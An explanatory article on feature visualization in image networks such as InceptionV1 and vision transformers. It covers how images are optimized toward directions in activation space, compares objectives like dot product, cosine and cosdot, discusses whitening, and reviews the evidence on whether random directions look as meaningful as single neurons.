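# Visualizing Directions in a Vision Network's Activation Space, and Whether Neurons Are Special Directions

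## What is a direction in activation space, and what does it mean to visualize one?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. Starting from random noise, a computer adjusts an image's pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen part of the network, and a person then looks at the result to work out what that part detects. The chosen part is often a single neuron, but it can also be a weighted mixture of many neurons. Researchers call such a mixture a direction because it corresponds to a direction in a vector space whose axes are the neurons. They have disagreed since 2013 about whether individual neurons deserve more attention than other directions.

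### How a layer turns an image into vectors

Much of this work concerns one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues presented it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It won the classification task in that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image with three colour values per pixel and passes it through 22 layers of adjustable weights.

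Most of these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer consists of filters, each a small block of weights. At a given location, a filter multiplies the numbers in a small window of the previous layer by its weights and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces it with zero. The layer applies each filter at every location, so a filter that responds to fur does so wherever fur appears in the photograph.

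The layer mixed4c, near the middle of InceptionV1, consists of parallel convolutions. It has 128 filters with a 1×1 window, 256 with a 3×3 window, 64 with a 5×5 window and 64 that follow a pooling step, for a total of 512. Each filter produces one number at each location on a 14 × 14 grid, so one photograph produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers at this layer.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture these numbers as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the filter. Slicing the cube at one filter gives a channel, a 14×14 map of where that filter responds. Slicing it at one position gives a column of 512 numbers, which describe one patch of the photograph. This column is the activation vector $h$, and mixed4c produces 196 such vectors per image. The literature uses "neuron" both for a single cell of the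 cube and for a whole channel. The cells of a channel share their weights and differ only in the image patch they cover, so here a neuron means one of the 512 detectors, regardless of position.

Activation space is the 512-dimensional vector space in which all these columns live. Each neuron is one axis of it. A direction is a vector $v$ in the same space, and the strength of that direction in a given patch is the dot product

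$$h \cdot v = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 + \dots + v_{512} h_{512}.$$

If $v$ has a 1 for neuron $i$ and zeros elsewhere (the basis vector $e_i$), the sum equals $h_i$, the activation of that neuron. Any other $v$ mixes neurons. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) defines a feature as the dot product of the network's activations with any chosen vector in the representation space.

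Suppose a layer has three neurons that respond to fur, curved edges and the colour blue, and an image patch gives the activations $h = (4, 3, 0)$. The projection of $h$ is 4 onto the fur axis and 3 onto the curve axis. Its projection onto the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1 like the axes, is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. So $v$ fits this patch better than either axis does, and one might call it "furry curve". Directions can also have negative entries, as in $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, "fur without blue", even though ReLU keeps the activations themselves at zero or above.

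A layer with 512 neurons has 512 axes, one per neuron, and infinitely many other directions. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, argue that looking only at the axes misses a good deal, since networks rarely use neurons in isolation. They compare neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet, which form a basis for English but reveal much less than common words do about what the language can express. Some neurons don't fit this analogy, because it assumes that each one is a clean unit from which the network composes everything else. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe neuron 55 in the later layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They find no shared property that would explain the combination. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

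### Making a picture by optimization

An activation vector and a direction are both lists of numbers without units. Feature visualization relates them to images. Erhan, Bengio and co-workers introduced the basic procedure, activation maximization, in 2009. The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes it as the reverse of training, because it changes the image while holding the weights fixed, instead of changing the weights to fit fixed images.

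The computer begins with an image $x$ of random noise, runs it through the network up to the chosen layer, and reads off the score $h(x) \cdot v$. It then computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, that is, how much the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It nudges all the pixels accordingly,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \big( h(x) \cdot v \big),$$

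where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps per image. The problem is not convex, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, so the climb can end on different peaks from different starting points. A finished picture is one input that the direction responds to strongly, with no guarantee that it is the strongest.

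The procedure mostly fails when run exactly as described. The image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that strongly activate the neuron but mean nothing to a human viewer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. They suspect that the patterns come partly from pooling and strided convolutions, which shrink the grid from layer to layer and create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They do not claim to understand the effect fully.

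The pictures are readable because the optimizer constrains the image, mostly in two simple ways. The first is a frequency penalty, which either subtracts from the score a term that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels (the total variation) or blurs the image slightly at each step. This suppresses noise, but also real sharp edges. The second is random transformation, which shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its score when shifted by a few pixels, while a dog's ear still looks like a dog's ear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also optimized the image's frequency components instead of its raw pixels, which slows the growth of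 fine patterns.

*SALVE* (2025) still uses this recipe. It starts from noise, penalizes total variation and large pixel values, and applies random transformations at every step. It visualizes entries in a learned dictionary of directions, the kind produced by a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active entries.

A stronger option is to train a second model on real photographs and require the picture to be plausible under that model. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the second model. Simple constraints have a milder version of this problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cautions that hand-designed regularizers may introduce biases from outside the network. Any feature visualization therefore depends on both the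 direction and a set of choices about what an image should look like.

### Searching a dataset instead

There is an older and simpler way to find out what a direction responds to, and the earliest evidence about random directions depends on it. One takes a large set $\mathcal{I}$ of existing images, runs each through the network, and keeps those with the highest scores. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as

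$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \, \langle \phi(x), v \rangle,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations in a layer, $v$ is either a basis vector or any other direction, and $\mathcal{I}$ contains only images that the network never met in training. Their comparison of neurons with random directions therefore rests on handwritten digits and photographs that already existed. No synthesized picture entered into it.

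Dataset search needs no regularization, and its results always look natural, but it can fail to distinguish features that occur together. If every husky in the collection stands on snow, a snow detector and a husky detector may have nearly the same top images. Optimization adds to the image only what raises the score, so it helps separate what causes the response from what accompanies it. Dataset search is also limited to images in the collection, and the 2019 survey notes that many of the most informative images may not be there.

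Optimization has the opposite fault, because it shows one extreme case and nothing of the range below it. In an example from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, neuron 143 in layer mixed4a seems to respond to fur texture. But its synthesized picture contains eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. The dataset examples also supported the fur reading, and they included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

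*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether photographs or synthesized images better help people predict what activates a channel in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for one channel, either photographs that drive its activation to an extreme or images synthesized by the 2017 method for the same purpose. They then picked which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with photographs, and they were also faster and more confident with photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesized images and 73% for photographs. The first experiment had just 10 participants, but a second with 23 replicated the result,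 and experts did no better than lay people.

So the synthesized images are informative, but ordinary photographs are more informative for this task. The task arguably favours photographs, since the test images were photographs from the same collection. Borowski and her colleagues chose them deliberately, arguing that practical questions about networks concern natural inputs. The experiment did not test whether viewers can tell cause from correlation, which is the advantage usually claimed for optimization. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues treat the two methods as complements. The optimized image establishes a causal link, and the dataset examples show how the neuron behaves in practice and whether it also responds to another kind of stimulus.

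### Adding neurons together

Neither method requires $v$ to be an axis. In the best-known demonstration, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took a neuron whose picture is black and white and another whose picture is a mosaic, and optimized one image for both. The result was a black-and-white mosaic. They compare this to the arithmetic that researchers had found in word embeddings, where adding and subtracting word vectors can give the vector of a related word.

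In the notation above, maximizing the sum of two activations $h_i + h_j$ is the same as maximizing $h \cdot (e_i + e_j)$, so visualizing both neurons at once means visualizing the direction midway between their axes. They also moved from one neuron to another by optimizing $(1-t)\,h_i + t\,h_j$ for values of $t$ between 0 and 1, with a small extra term to keep the successive pictures aligned. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same idea of combining neurons. It identifies the neurons that contributed to a particular prediction and then synthesizes a single image for the sum of their activations.

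The mosaic shows that visualizing a sum of neurons can produce a picture that combines their meanings. It does not show how often this happens, because its makers chose a pair that works. A high sum also doesn't require both neurons to be active. A large enough activation of one neuron raises $h_i + h_j$ as much as moderate activations of both, so the optimizer can neglect one of them. Later work changed the objective partly to give the angle of $h$ more weight relative to its size.

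Vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, cut the image into patches and carry one vector per patch from layer to layer, so the same notions apply. In the common model ViT-B/16, a 224×224 image again gives a 14×14 grid (*Teaching Matters*, 2022). In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues obtained readable pictures for neurons in this model's feed-forward layers, which expand each patch vector from 768 entries to 3,072. They obtained mostly noise for the 768-entry keys, queries and values that the patches use to exchange information.

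### Two open questions

Any direction can be visualized, so the hard part is choosing which ones are worth visualizing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and did not know whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

Neurons are the obvious directions to visualize, if only because the network already defines them and there are few enough to inspect one by one. Yet some are polysemantic, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that random directions look just as meaningful, a claim the 2017 article accepted only in part. The choice of network may also matter. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues say they worked with GoogLeNet because its neurons seem "unusually semantically meaningful", which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from it. It is unclear whether single neurons are among the best directions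 to look at or only the easiest to find.

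## How is an image optimized toward a chosen direction?

The optimizer changes pixels, and the activation vector $h$ changes only as a consequence. If an objective $F$ depends on the image $x$ through $h$ alone, the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x F = J^\top \, \nabla_h F.$$

$J$ contains the derivative of every neuron with respect to every pixel, and it depends only on the network and the current image. The objective determines $\nabla_h F$, which has one number per neuron for how strongly the optimizer pushes that neuron up or down. We can therefore compare objectives by comparing their $\nabla_h F$. In the gradients below, $v$ has length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$, and $\hat h = h/\|h\|$.

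### The dot product

For $F = h \cdot v$ the gradient is simply

$$\nabla_h F = v.$$

The gradient of the score $h \cdot v$ with respect to the activation $h$ is $v$, whatever $h$ currently is. When $v$ combines two neurons, the optimizer can therefore raise the score by activating one and neglecting the other. For example, if $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, an activation of $(10, 0)$ scores 7.07, while $(3, 3)$, which points exactly along $v$, scores only 4.24.

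So far $h$ is the activation vector at a single position. One can also add up the score over all positions,

$$F = \sum_{x,y} h_{x,y} \cdot v,$$

which gives the gradient $v$ at each of them. Libraries usually take the mean instead of the sum, and that only rescales it. The resulting picture looks quite different, though. Lucent's *Native Objectives*, a documentation page for a PyTorch library for feature visualization, explains why: a convolutional network responds to a feature in the same way wherever it appears, so averaging over positions yields the same feature repeated across the image, while a single position should yield one instance. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from the averaged version. Neither version closes the loophole, since one large neuron can still supply the whole score at every position.

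### Cosine, and a compromise

The obvious repair is to score only the angle:

$$F = \cos\theta = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \nabla_h F = \frac{v - \cos\theta \, \hat h}{\|h\|}.$$

This gradient is always at right angles to $h$, so it turns the activation vector without stretching it. At $a = (10,0)$ it equals $(0, 0.07)$, which raises only the second neuron's activation. At $b$ it is zero, because $b$ already points in the chosen direction.

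But $(0.03, 0.03)$ points in the same direction as $(3,3)$, so cosine gives both the same score. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, reject plain cosine because it could return images that barely activate either of the neurons under study. The gradient also has length $\sin\theta / \|h\|$, which shrinks toward zero when $h$ is large and when $h$ points almost opposite to $v$, where a strong gradient would be most useful. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) identifies both cases in network training and proves that optimizing the cosine makes the vectors grow, so the first case is unavoidable there. In feature visualization, the optimizer changes pixels and not the vectors directly, so the vectors need not grow.

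*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* combines the two scores by multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine:

$$F_n = \frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n} = (h \cdot v)\cos^n\theta .$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_h F_n = \cos^n\theta \,\big[(n+1)\,v - n\cos\theta\,\hat h\,\big].$$

When $n = 0$, $F_n$ is the dot product. The gradient has one component along $h$, which stretches the vector, and one perpendicular to $h$, which turns it. The ratio of the turning component to the stretching component is $\tan\theta$ for the dot product and $(n+1)\tan\theta$ for $F_n$, so a larger $n$ gives more weight to angle relative to length. At $a = (10,0)$ with $n = 2$, the gradient is $(0.35, 1.06)$, which is three times as large for the inactive neuron as for the active one.

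The scores for the two example activations change accordingly:

| Exponent $n$ | $a = (10, 0)$ | $b = (3, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dot product) | 7.07 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 4.24 |

The lopsided activation still scores higher than $b$ at $n = 1$, but lower from $n = 2$ on. Because $F_n$ grows in proportion to $\|h\|$, a large enough lopsided activation can still outscore $b$ at any exponent, but a higher exponent increases the size required. To match $b$'s score, a single neuron needs an activation of 6 with the dot product and 24 at $n = 4$.

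Hamblin and colleagues call this objective "cosdot" and use an exponent of 4 throughout. The default exponent in Xplique, another open-source library, is 2, according to the *Feature Visualization* page of its documentation.

Hamblin's experiment also shows that even a good objective cannot produce a combination the network is unable to represent. For each pair of InceptionV1 neurons tested, the experiment optimized images toward 60 angles evenly spaced around the full circle, five times per angle. In an early layer, two neurons that respond to gratings of opposite orientation almost never fire together on ImageNet photographs, and the optimizer could hardly make them fire together either. Other pairs were just as rarely active together in photographs, yet optimization combined them easily. Two further pairs had no correlation on photographs. In one, raising either neuron lowered the other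 in proportion, while in the second both could be high at once. For some directions between two neurons, then, a poor picture may result from a limit of the network, in which case changing the exponent will not fix it.

### When the cosine is negative

If $n$ is odd and $h \cdot v$ is negative, maximizing $F_n$ turns $h$ further away from $v$, because $(h \cdot v)^{n+1}$ is positive. With $n = 1$, for example, the score is $\|h\|\|v\|\cos^2\theta$, which is the same for $h$ and $-h$. If $n$ is even, the score keeps the sign of $h \cdot v$. For any $n$ above zero, the gradient is zero when $h$ is at right angles to $v$, so optimization can't make progress from that starting point.

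In a ReLU layer, the sign problem can arise for random directions but not for single neurons, whose activations, and hence dot products, are never negative. For a fixed $h$ with 512 entries and a random $v$, the cosine is centered on zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{512} = 0.044$, so about half of all random directions start with a negative cosine. If a comparison of neurons with random directions used an odd exponent and no safeguard, optimization would move the image away from the chosen direction for many of the random ones.

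*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the atlas with Lucid, a TensorFlow library for feature visualization, includes a safeguard that lets the optimizer move toward $v$ even when the cosine is small or negative. The code replaces any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1, raises the result to the fourth power and multiplies it by the unmodified dot product. A negative dot product therefore stays negative, and below the floor the gradient is 0.0001 times $v$. The small factor should matter little because the notebook uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient.

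The same code takes the mean over the 512 channels where the formula has a sum, and it divides by $\|h\|$ but not by $\|v\|$, so the value it uses as the cosine is actually $\|v\|\cos\theta/512$. For a $v$ of length 1, this value is never more than 0.002, which is below the floor, so the objective becomes the plain dot product times a constant. By this calculation, the cosine only affects the objective when $v$ is longer than about 51. Whether the notebook's own vectors are that long depends on the scale of the activations.

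Lucent's documentation lists two functions for directions, one for the whole layer and one for a single position, which is the central one by default. Neither takes a cosine exponent as an argument, and the documentation gives no formula, so users have to read the source code to learn how a negative cosine is handled. Xplique's exponent is 2 by default, and because this is even, it preserves the sign in the formula as written.

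### Whitening

Neurons differ in how much they vary. Suppose that across many photographs the first neuron has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, and that the two are uncorrelated. Their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a scatter plot of their activations is a cloud three times as wide as it is tall. Whitening squeezes the cloud into a round one by dividing each neuron by its standard deviation. When neurons are correlated, it also removes the correlation. Taking the dot product in the squeezed coordinates is the same as keeping the original coordinates and replacing $v$ with $\Sigma^{-1}v$. For $v = (1,1)$,

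$$\Sigma^{-1} v = \left(\tfrac{1}{9},\, 1\right),$$

so the objective changes from $h_1 + h_2$ to $h_1/9 + h_2$. The neuron that varies a lot anyway now counts for much less.

Whitening the activations changes the objective. The whitening in *Feature Visualization* is applied to the image's frequencies and colours instead, so it changes the optimizer's path and which local maximum it reaches, but not the maxima themselves.

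*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that whitening "can help improve feature visualization" but says the effect is not yet fully understood. A short calculation suggests part of the reason. Assume that a roughly natural-looking image can only produce activations inside the cloud, say on the ellipse $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h = 1$, where $h$ is measured from the centre of the cloud. The point on that ellipse with the largest $h \cdot v$ is proportional to $\Sigma v$. For $v = (1,1)$ that is $(9,1)$, so the image would mostly show what the first neuron detects. If the objective uses $\Sigma^{-1}v$ instead, the best point is proportional to $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}v = v$, and the image's activations point along $v$ as intended. Real optimized images don't stay on an ellipse, so this is at best a partial explanation.

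The notebook differs from this version in two ways. It inverts the average of $h h^\top$ without first subtracting the mean activation, so its matrix is not the covariance. This matters because the means are well above zero after a ReLU. If the neurons in the example have means of 3 and 1, the notebook's method turns $(1,1)$ into about $(-0.04,\ 0.56)$, and the optimizer suppresses the first neuron. The notebook also whitens only $v$ and measures the length of $h$ in the original coordinates. The resulting cosine is highest when $h$ lines up with $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which is roughly the second neuron alone in the covariance example. If the cosine were computed entirely in whitened coordinates, it would be highest when $h$ lines up with $v$. With the notebook's cosine, a large exponent would therefore work against the whitening.

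### Readout directions and encoding directions

Whether to whiten depends on whether $v$ is a readout direction or an encoding direction. A readout direction $r$ is used to measure how strongly a feature is present, through the dot product $h \cdot r$. The weights that the next layer applies to $h$ are readout directions, as are the weights of a classifier trained on activations. An encoding direction $e$ is the vector added to $h$ when a feature is present. Averaged activation vectors are closer to encoding directions. A sparse autoencoder has both kinds, with readout directions in its encoder and encoding directions in its decoder.

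The two generally differ, even for the same feature. Write

$$h = z\,e + \varepsilon,$$

where $z$ is how strongly the feature is present and $\varepsilon$ is everything else going on in the layer, uncorrelated with $z$. Measure everything relative to its mean. The covariance between $h$ and $z$ is then $\mathrm{Var}(z)\,e$, and the best linear estimate of $z$ from $h$ uses the weights

$$r = \mathrm{Var}(z)\,\Sigma^{-1} e .$$

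Up to scale, this is the whitened vector. Suppose a feature adds $(1,1)$ to two uncorrelated neurons, and the first has a variance of 9 while the second has a variance of 1. The best detector for the feature relies mostly on the second neuron, with weights proportional to $(1/9, 1)$. The direction a feature adds and the direction that best detects it are the same for every feature only when all neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

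An encoding direction therefore has to be multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$ before it is used in a dot-product objective, because the plain dot product would also measure whatever else moves the same neurons. A readout direction doesn't need this correction, since the network or the researcher already uses $h \cdot r$ as the measurement. Whitening a readout direction would apply the correction twice. In the example, the weights would change from $(1/9, 1)$ to $(1/81, 1)$, and the image would be optimized almost entirely for the second neuron.

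A single neuron's activation $h_i$ is a readout, and whitening the neuron's direction gives a different readout. For example, if two neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, multiplying the first neuron's axis $(1, 0)$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives $(1.33, -0.67)$, which is proportional to the first neuron minus half of the second. A study that whitens every direction, including the neurons, therefore no longer compares single neurons with other directions.

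### How close can a random direction get?

A random direction usually has negative entries, but activations after a ReLU are never negative, so $h$ cannot align fully with it. The following calculation, which is not an experimental result, shows how large the misalignment is.

Draw the entries of $v$ independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Among all $h$ without negative entries, the one closest in angle to $v$ copies the positive entries of $v$ and sets the rest to zero. Call this vector $v_+$. Its cosine with $v$ is

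$$\frac{v_+ \cdot v}{\|v_+\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\|v_+\|}{\|v\|} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac12} \approx 0.71,$$

because on average the positive entries carry half of the squared length of $v$. With 512 neurons the value varies little from one random direction to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The axis of a single neuron has no negative entries, and an activation in which only that neuron fires would reach a cosine of 1.

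Under an objective with $n = 4$, the score for a given length of $h$ is proportional to $\cos^5\theta$, so a random direction can reach at most about 0.18 of the score a neuron's axis can reach in principle. The random direction's negative entries can only push the optimizer to keep certain neurons off. Two random directions that differ only in their negative entries have the same best-aligned $h$, so their pictures may look much alike.

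The neurons' advantage is smaller in practice, because no image patch activates one neuron and leaves the other 511 inactive. If 25 neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, the cosine with each of the 25 axes is only $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. The advantage also isn't specific to neuron axes. Any direction without negative entries can in principle reach a cosine of 1, including an average of real activations or a random direction with its minus signs removed. A fairer test would compare neurons with random directions that have no negative entries, or at least report the cosine that each image achieved.

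### Changing the image instead of the objective

All these objectives depend on the optimizer finding a readable image, which became harder as networks changed. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) examined images made with the 2017 recipe for the class outputs of a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs, a problem that did not appear in older networks such as VGG. The recipe favours low frequencies by scaling them up, and Fel and colleagues suspect that in very deep networks this is no longer enough to suppress high frequencies.

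Their method, MACO, starts from the fact that any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognize objects mainly from the phase. MACO fixes every magnitude $r$ at its average over ImageNet and lets the optimizer change only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \Big[ F\big(h(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})))\big) \Big],$$

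where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and $\tau$ is a random crop plus a little noise. An optimizer restricted in this way cannot flood the image with fine patterns, and there are half as many numbers to adjust.

MACO restricts which images the optimization can reach but leaves $\nabla_h F$ in the first formula above unchanged. One neuron with a large activation can therefore still dominate the dot product, as it could under the older method. The choice of objective is independent of the restriction on images, and Hamblin and colleagues combined the cosdot objective with techniques from MACO.

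Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe on 500 ImageNet classes. When the pictures were optimized for a vision transformer, six other pretrained networks recognized the intended class in 48% to 84% of MACO's pictures and 25% to 62% of the 2017 recipe's. In a separate study, 174 participants saw a picture for a class output, then two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to say which copy would activate the output more. MACO's pictures helped significantly more than the 2017 recipe's, which did not differ significantly from showing no picture. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

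The more natural pictures reach lower activations. In a test on another transformer, removing the random crops, the noise, and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the class score from 5.12 to 11.7 but made the pictures less natural by both measures used. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to leave the range of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and a constraint like theirs discourages this.

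*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches a new image's activations to those of reference images instead of maximizing them. The references, usually 50, are photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate a neuron. For each channel in several layers, the method sorts each reference image's activations from highest to lowest and averages the sorted lists. The optimizer then adjusts the new image to bring its sorted activations close to this average at every rank. The gradient on each activation is proportional to its distance from the reference value of the same rank, so it shrinks as the activation approaches that value and reverses if the activation overshoots. A single neuron therefore can't dominate the score as $h_1$ does in the example above. Tiling the image with copies of a pattern doesn't help either, unless the references contain similar repetition.

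VITAL can weight each activation by its relevance to the target, which it computes by passing a relevance score backward through the network. To visualize a direction, Görgün and colleagues start with reference images that activate it strongly. In each image, they find the position where the cosine between $h$ and the direction is highest, put the direction there as the starting relevance, and pass it backward. The resulting picture shows what usually accompanies the direction in photographs, filtered by relevance, so the method is closer to a dataset search than to gradient ascent on $h \cdot v$. For the class "agaric", a mushroom, the picture made with relevance weights concentrates on the cap, while the one made without them is easier to recognize as a whole mushroom.

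On the vision transformer ViT-L-16, the network assigned 99.8% of VITAL's class pictures to the right class, against 44.3% for MACO and 25.3% for the 2017 recipe. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized 68.2%, 3.9% and 1.7% respectively. The comparison favors VITAL because it copies the statistics of real photographs of the class, which the other two methods don't use. VITAL's results for neurons inside a network are more modest. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, a convolutional network, its images produced slightly higher activations on average than the 50 strongest ImageNet images, while the other two methods' images produced clearly lower ones. VITAL also beat MACO for such neurons in ratings by 58 participants.

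Neither paper measures how well its method draws an arbitrary direction inside a vision transformer. Their transformer scores are for class outputs, which are readout directions of the final layer. Fel and colleagues show pictures for channels in the middle of one transformer, but their examples for mixed directions come from ResNet50. Görgün and colleagues leave a relevance method designed for transformers to future work. The vectors that a transformer carries from layer to layer can have negative entries, so the limit of 0.71 does not apply to them, and a random direction is in principle as reachable as a neuron's axis. But a single neuron can also start out negative, and an odd exponent without a floor could then send it the wrong way, as it could any other direction.

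## Do random directions look as meaningful as single neurons?

Szegedy and colleagues first claimed in 2013 that random directions look as meaningful as single neurons, in a paper now better known for its work on adversarial examples. Researchers at the time usually studied a layer by searching a dataset for the images that most activated each unit. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this assumes the units form a special basis, and they tested the assumption by repeating the search with random directions.

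### The 2013 comparison

They ran the test on a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The images came from the MNIST test set and the ImageNet validation set. For each network they printed one row of top images for each of four units and four random directions, and labelled each row with what they thought its images had in common:

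| Network | Single units | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | lower round stroke; upper round or lower straight stroke; left, upper round stroke; diagonal straight stroke | upper straight or lower round stroke; lower left loop; round top stroke; right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | white, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

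The two columns look alike. Each has a digit label containing "or" and a vague label for photographs ("postures", "spread shapes"). Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole carries the semantic information.

This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. They reported no ratings or counts, and they did not say whether the person writing the labels knew which rows came from units. They also did not say how many random directions they drew or how they picked the four they showed, although they did say that they chose the paper's adversarial examples at random, with no selection afterwards. Even if the four AlexNet directions were an unselected sample, all four would look meaningful about one time in twenty if only 47% of random directions were meaningful. It is also unclear which MNIST network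 they used. They called it convolutional, but the only MNIST architectures they listed are fully connected networks and a classifier on top of an autoencoder.

The search also showed only the images with the highest activations. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so a row of ten would be the top 0.02%. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of analysis describes a particular subset of inputs and does not explain the network's behaviour on the rest. Like any dataset search, this one could not separate cause from correlation.

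The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a more basic problem in slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). People are very good at finding links between random objects. He cited an experiment in which participants found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words, and asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large random set of images. His objection applies equally to the older claim that single units are meaningful, which also rested on people looking at top images without a baseline.

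Later work shows that the baseline can be high and can differ between networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a control for Borowski and colleagues' two-choice task, which shows participants both strongly and weakly activating reference images. They replaced the strongly activating images with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which should carry almost no information about the feature. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% by chance. They could use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 had scored higher than the transformer in an earlier study, but measuring each score from its own baseline reversed the order. Neurons and random directions could also have different baselines, and nobody measured either in 2013.

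### Optimized pictures of random directions

In 2017 *Feature Visualization* added optimized images to the comparison. It shows several random directions, each with dataset examples and an optimized image, and many of the optimized images are readable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that random directions "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than basis directions".

They reported this from experience and didn't say how many directions they inspected, how they judged them or what share looked meaningful. They also picked the displayed directions by hand for interpretability, as they noted in the caption. The pictures therefore show that some random directions in GoogLeNet produce readable images, but not how many do. Olah and his co-authors considered their experience broadly consistent with both Szegedy's result and *Network Dissection* (2017), in which interpretability fell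 as the researchers rotated a layer's basis away from the neurons. Both results can be true if random directions are often meaningful but neurons are meaningful more often.

### Why a random direction can look meaningful

A simple model shows how the top images for a random direction can have something in common, even though the direction has no connection to anything the network learned. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

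Suppose that every activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j .$$

Each $f_j$ is a vector of length 1 that stands for one feature, such as "white dog", and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature in the image, which is zero for most features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same form to generate synthetic activations, with feature directions drawn at random. The number of features $m$ can exceed the number of neurons, a situation known as superposition. Take 512 neurons and 2,000 features with random directions, and draw a random $v$ of length 1. Its score on an image is

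$$h \cdot v = \sum_j a_j \,(f_j \cdot v),$$

so each active feature counts in proportion to its overlap $f_j \cdot v$ with the random direction.

The overlaps have the same standard deviation as the random cosines calculated earlier, about 0.044, so $v$ is almost perpendicular to a typical feature. With 2,000 features, the largest overlap is on average about 3.4 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.15, so even the best-matching feature is at an angle of about 81 degrees to $v$.

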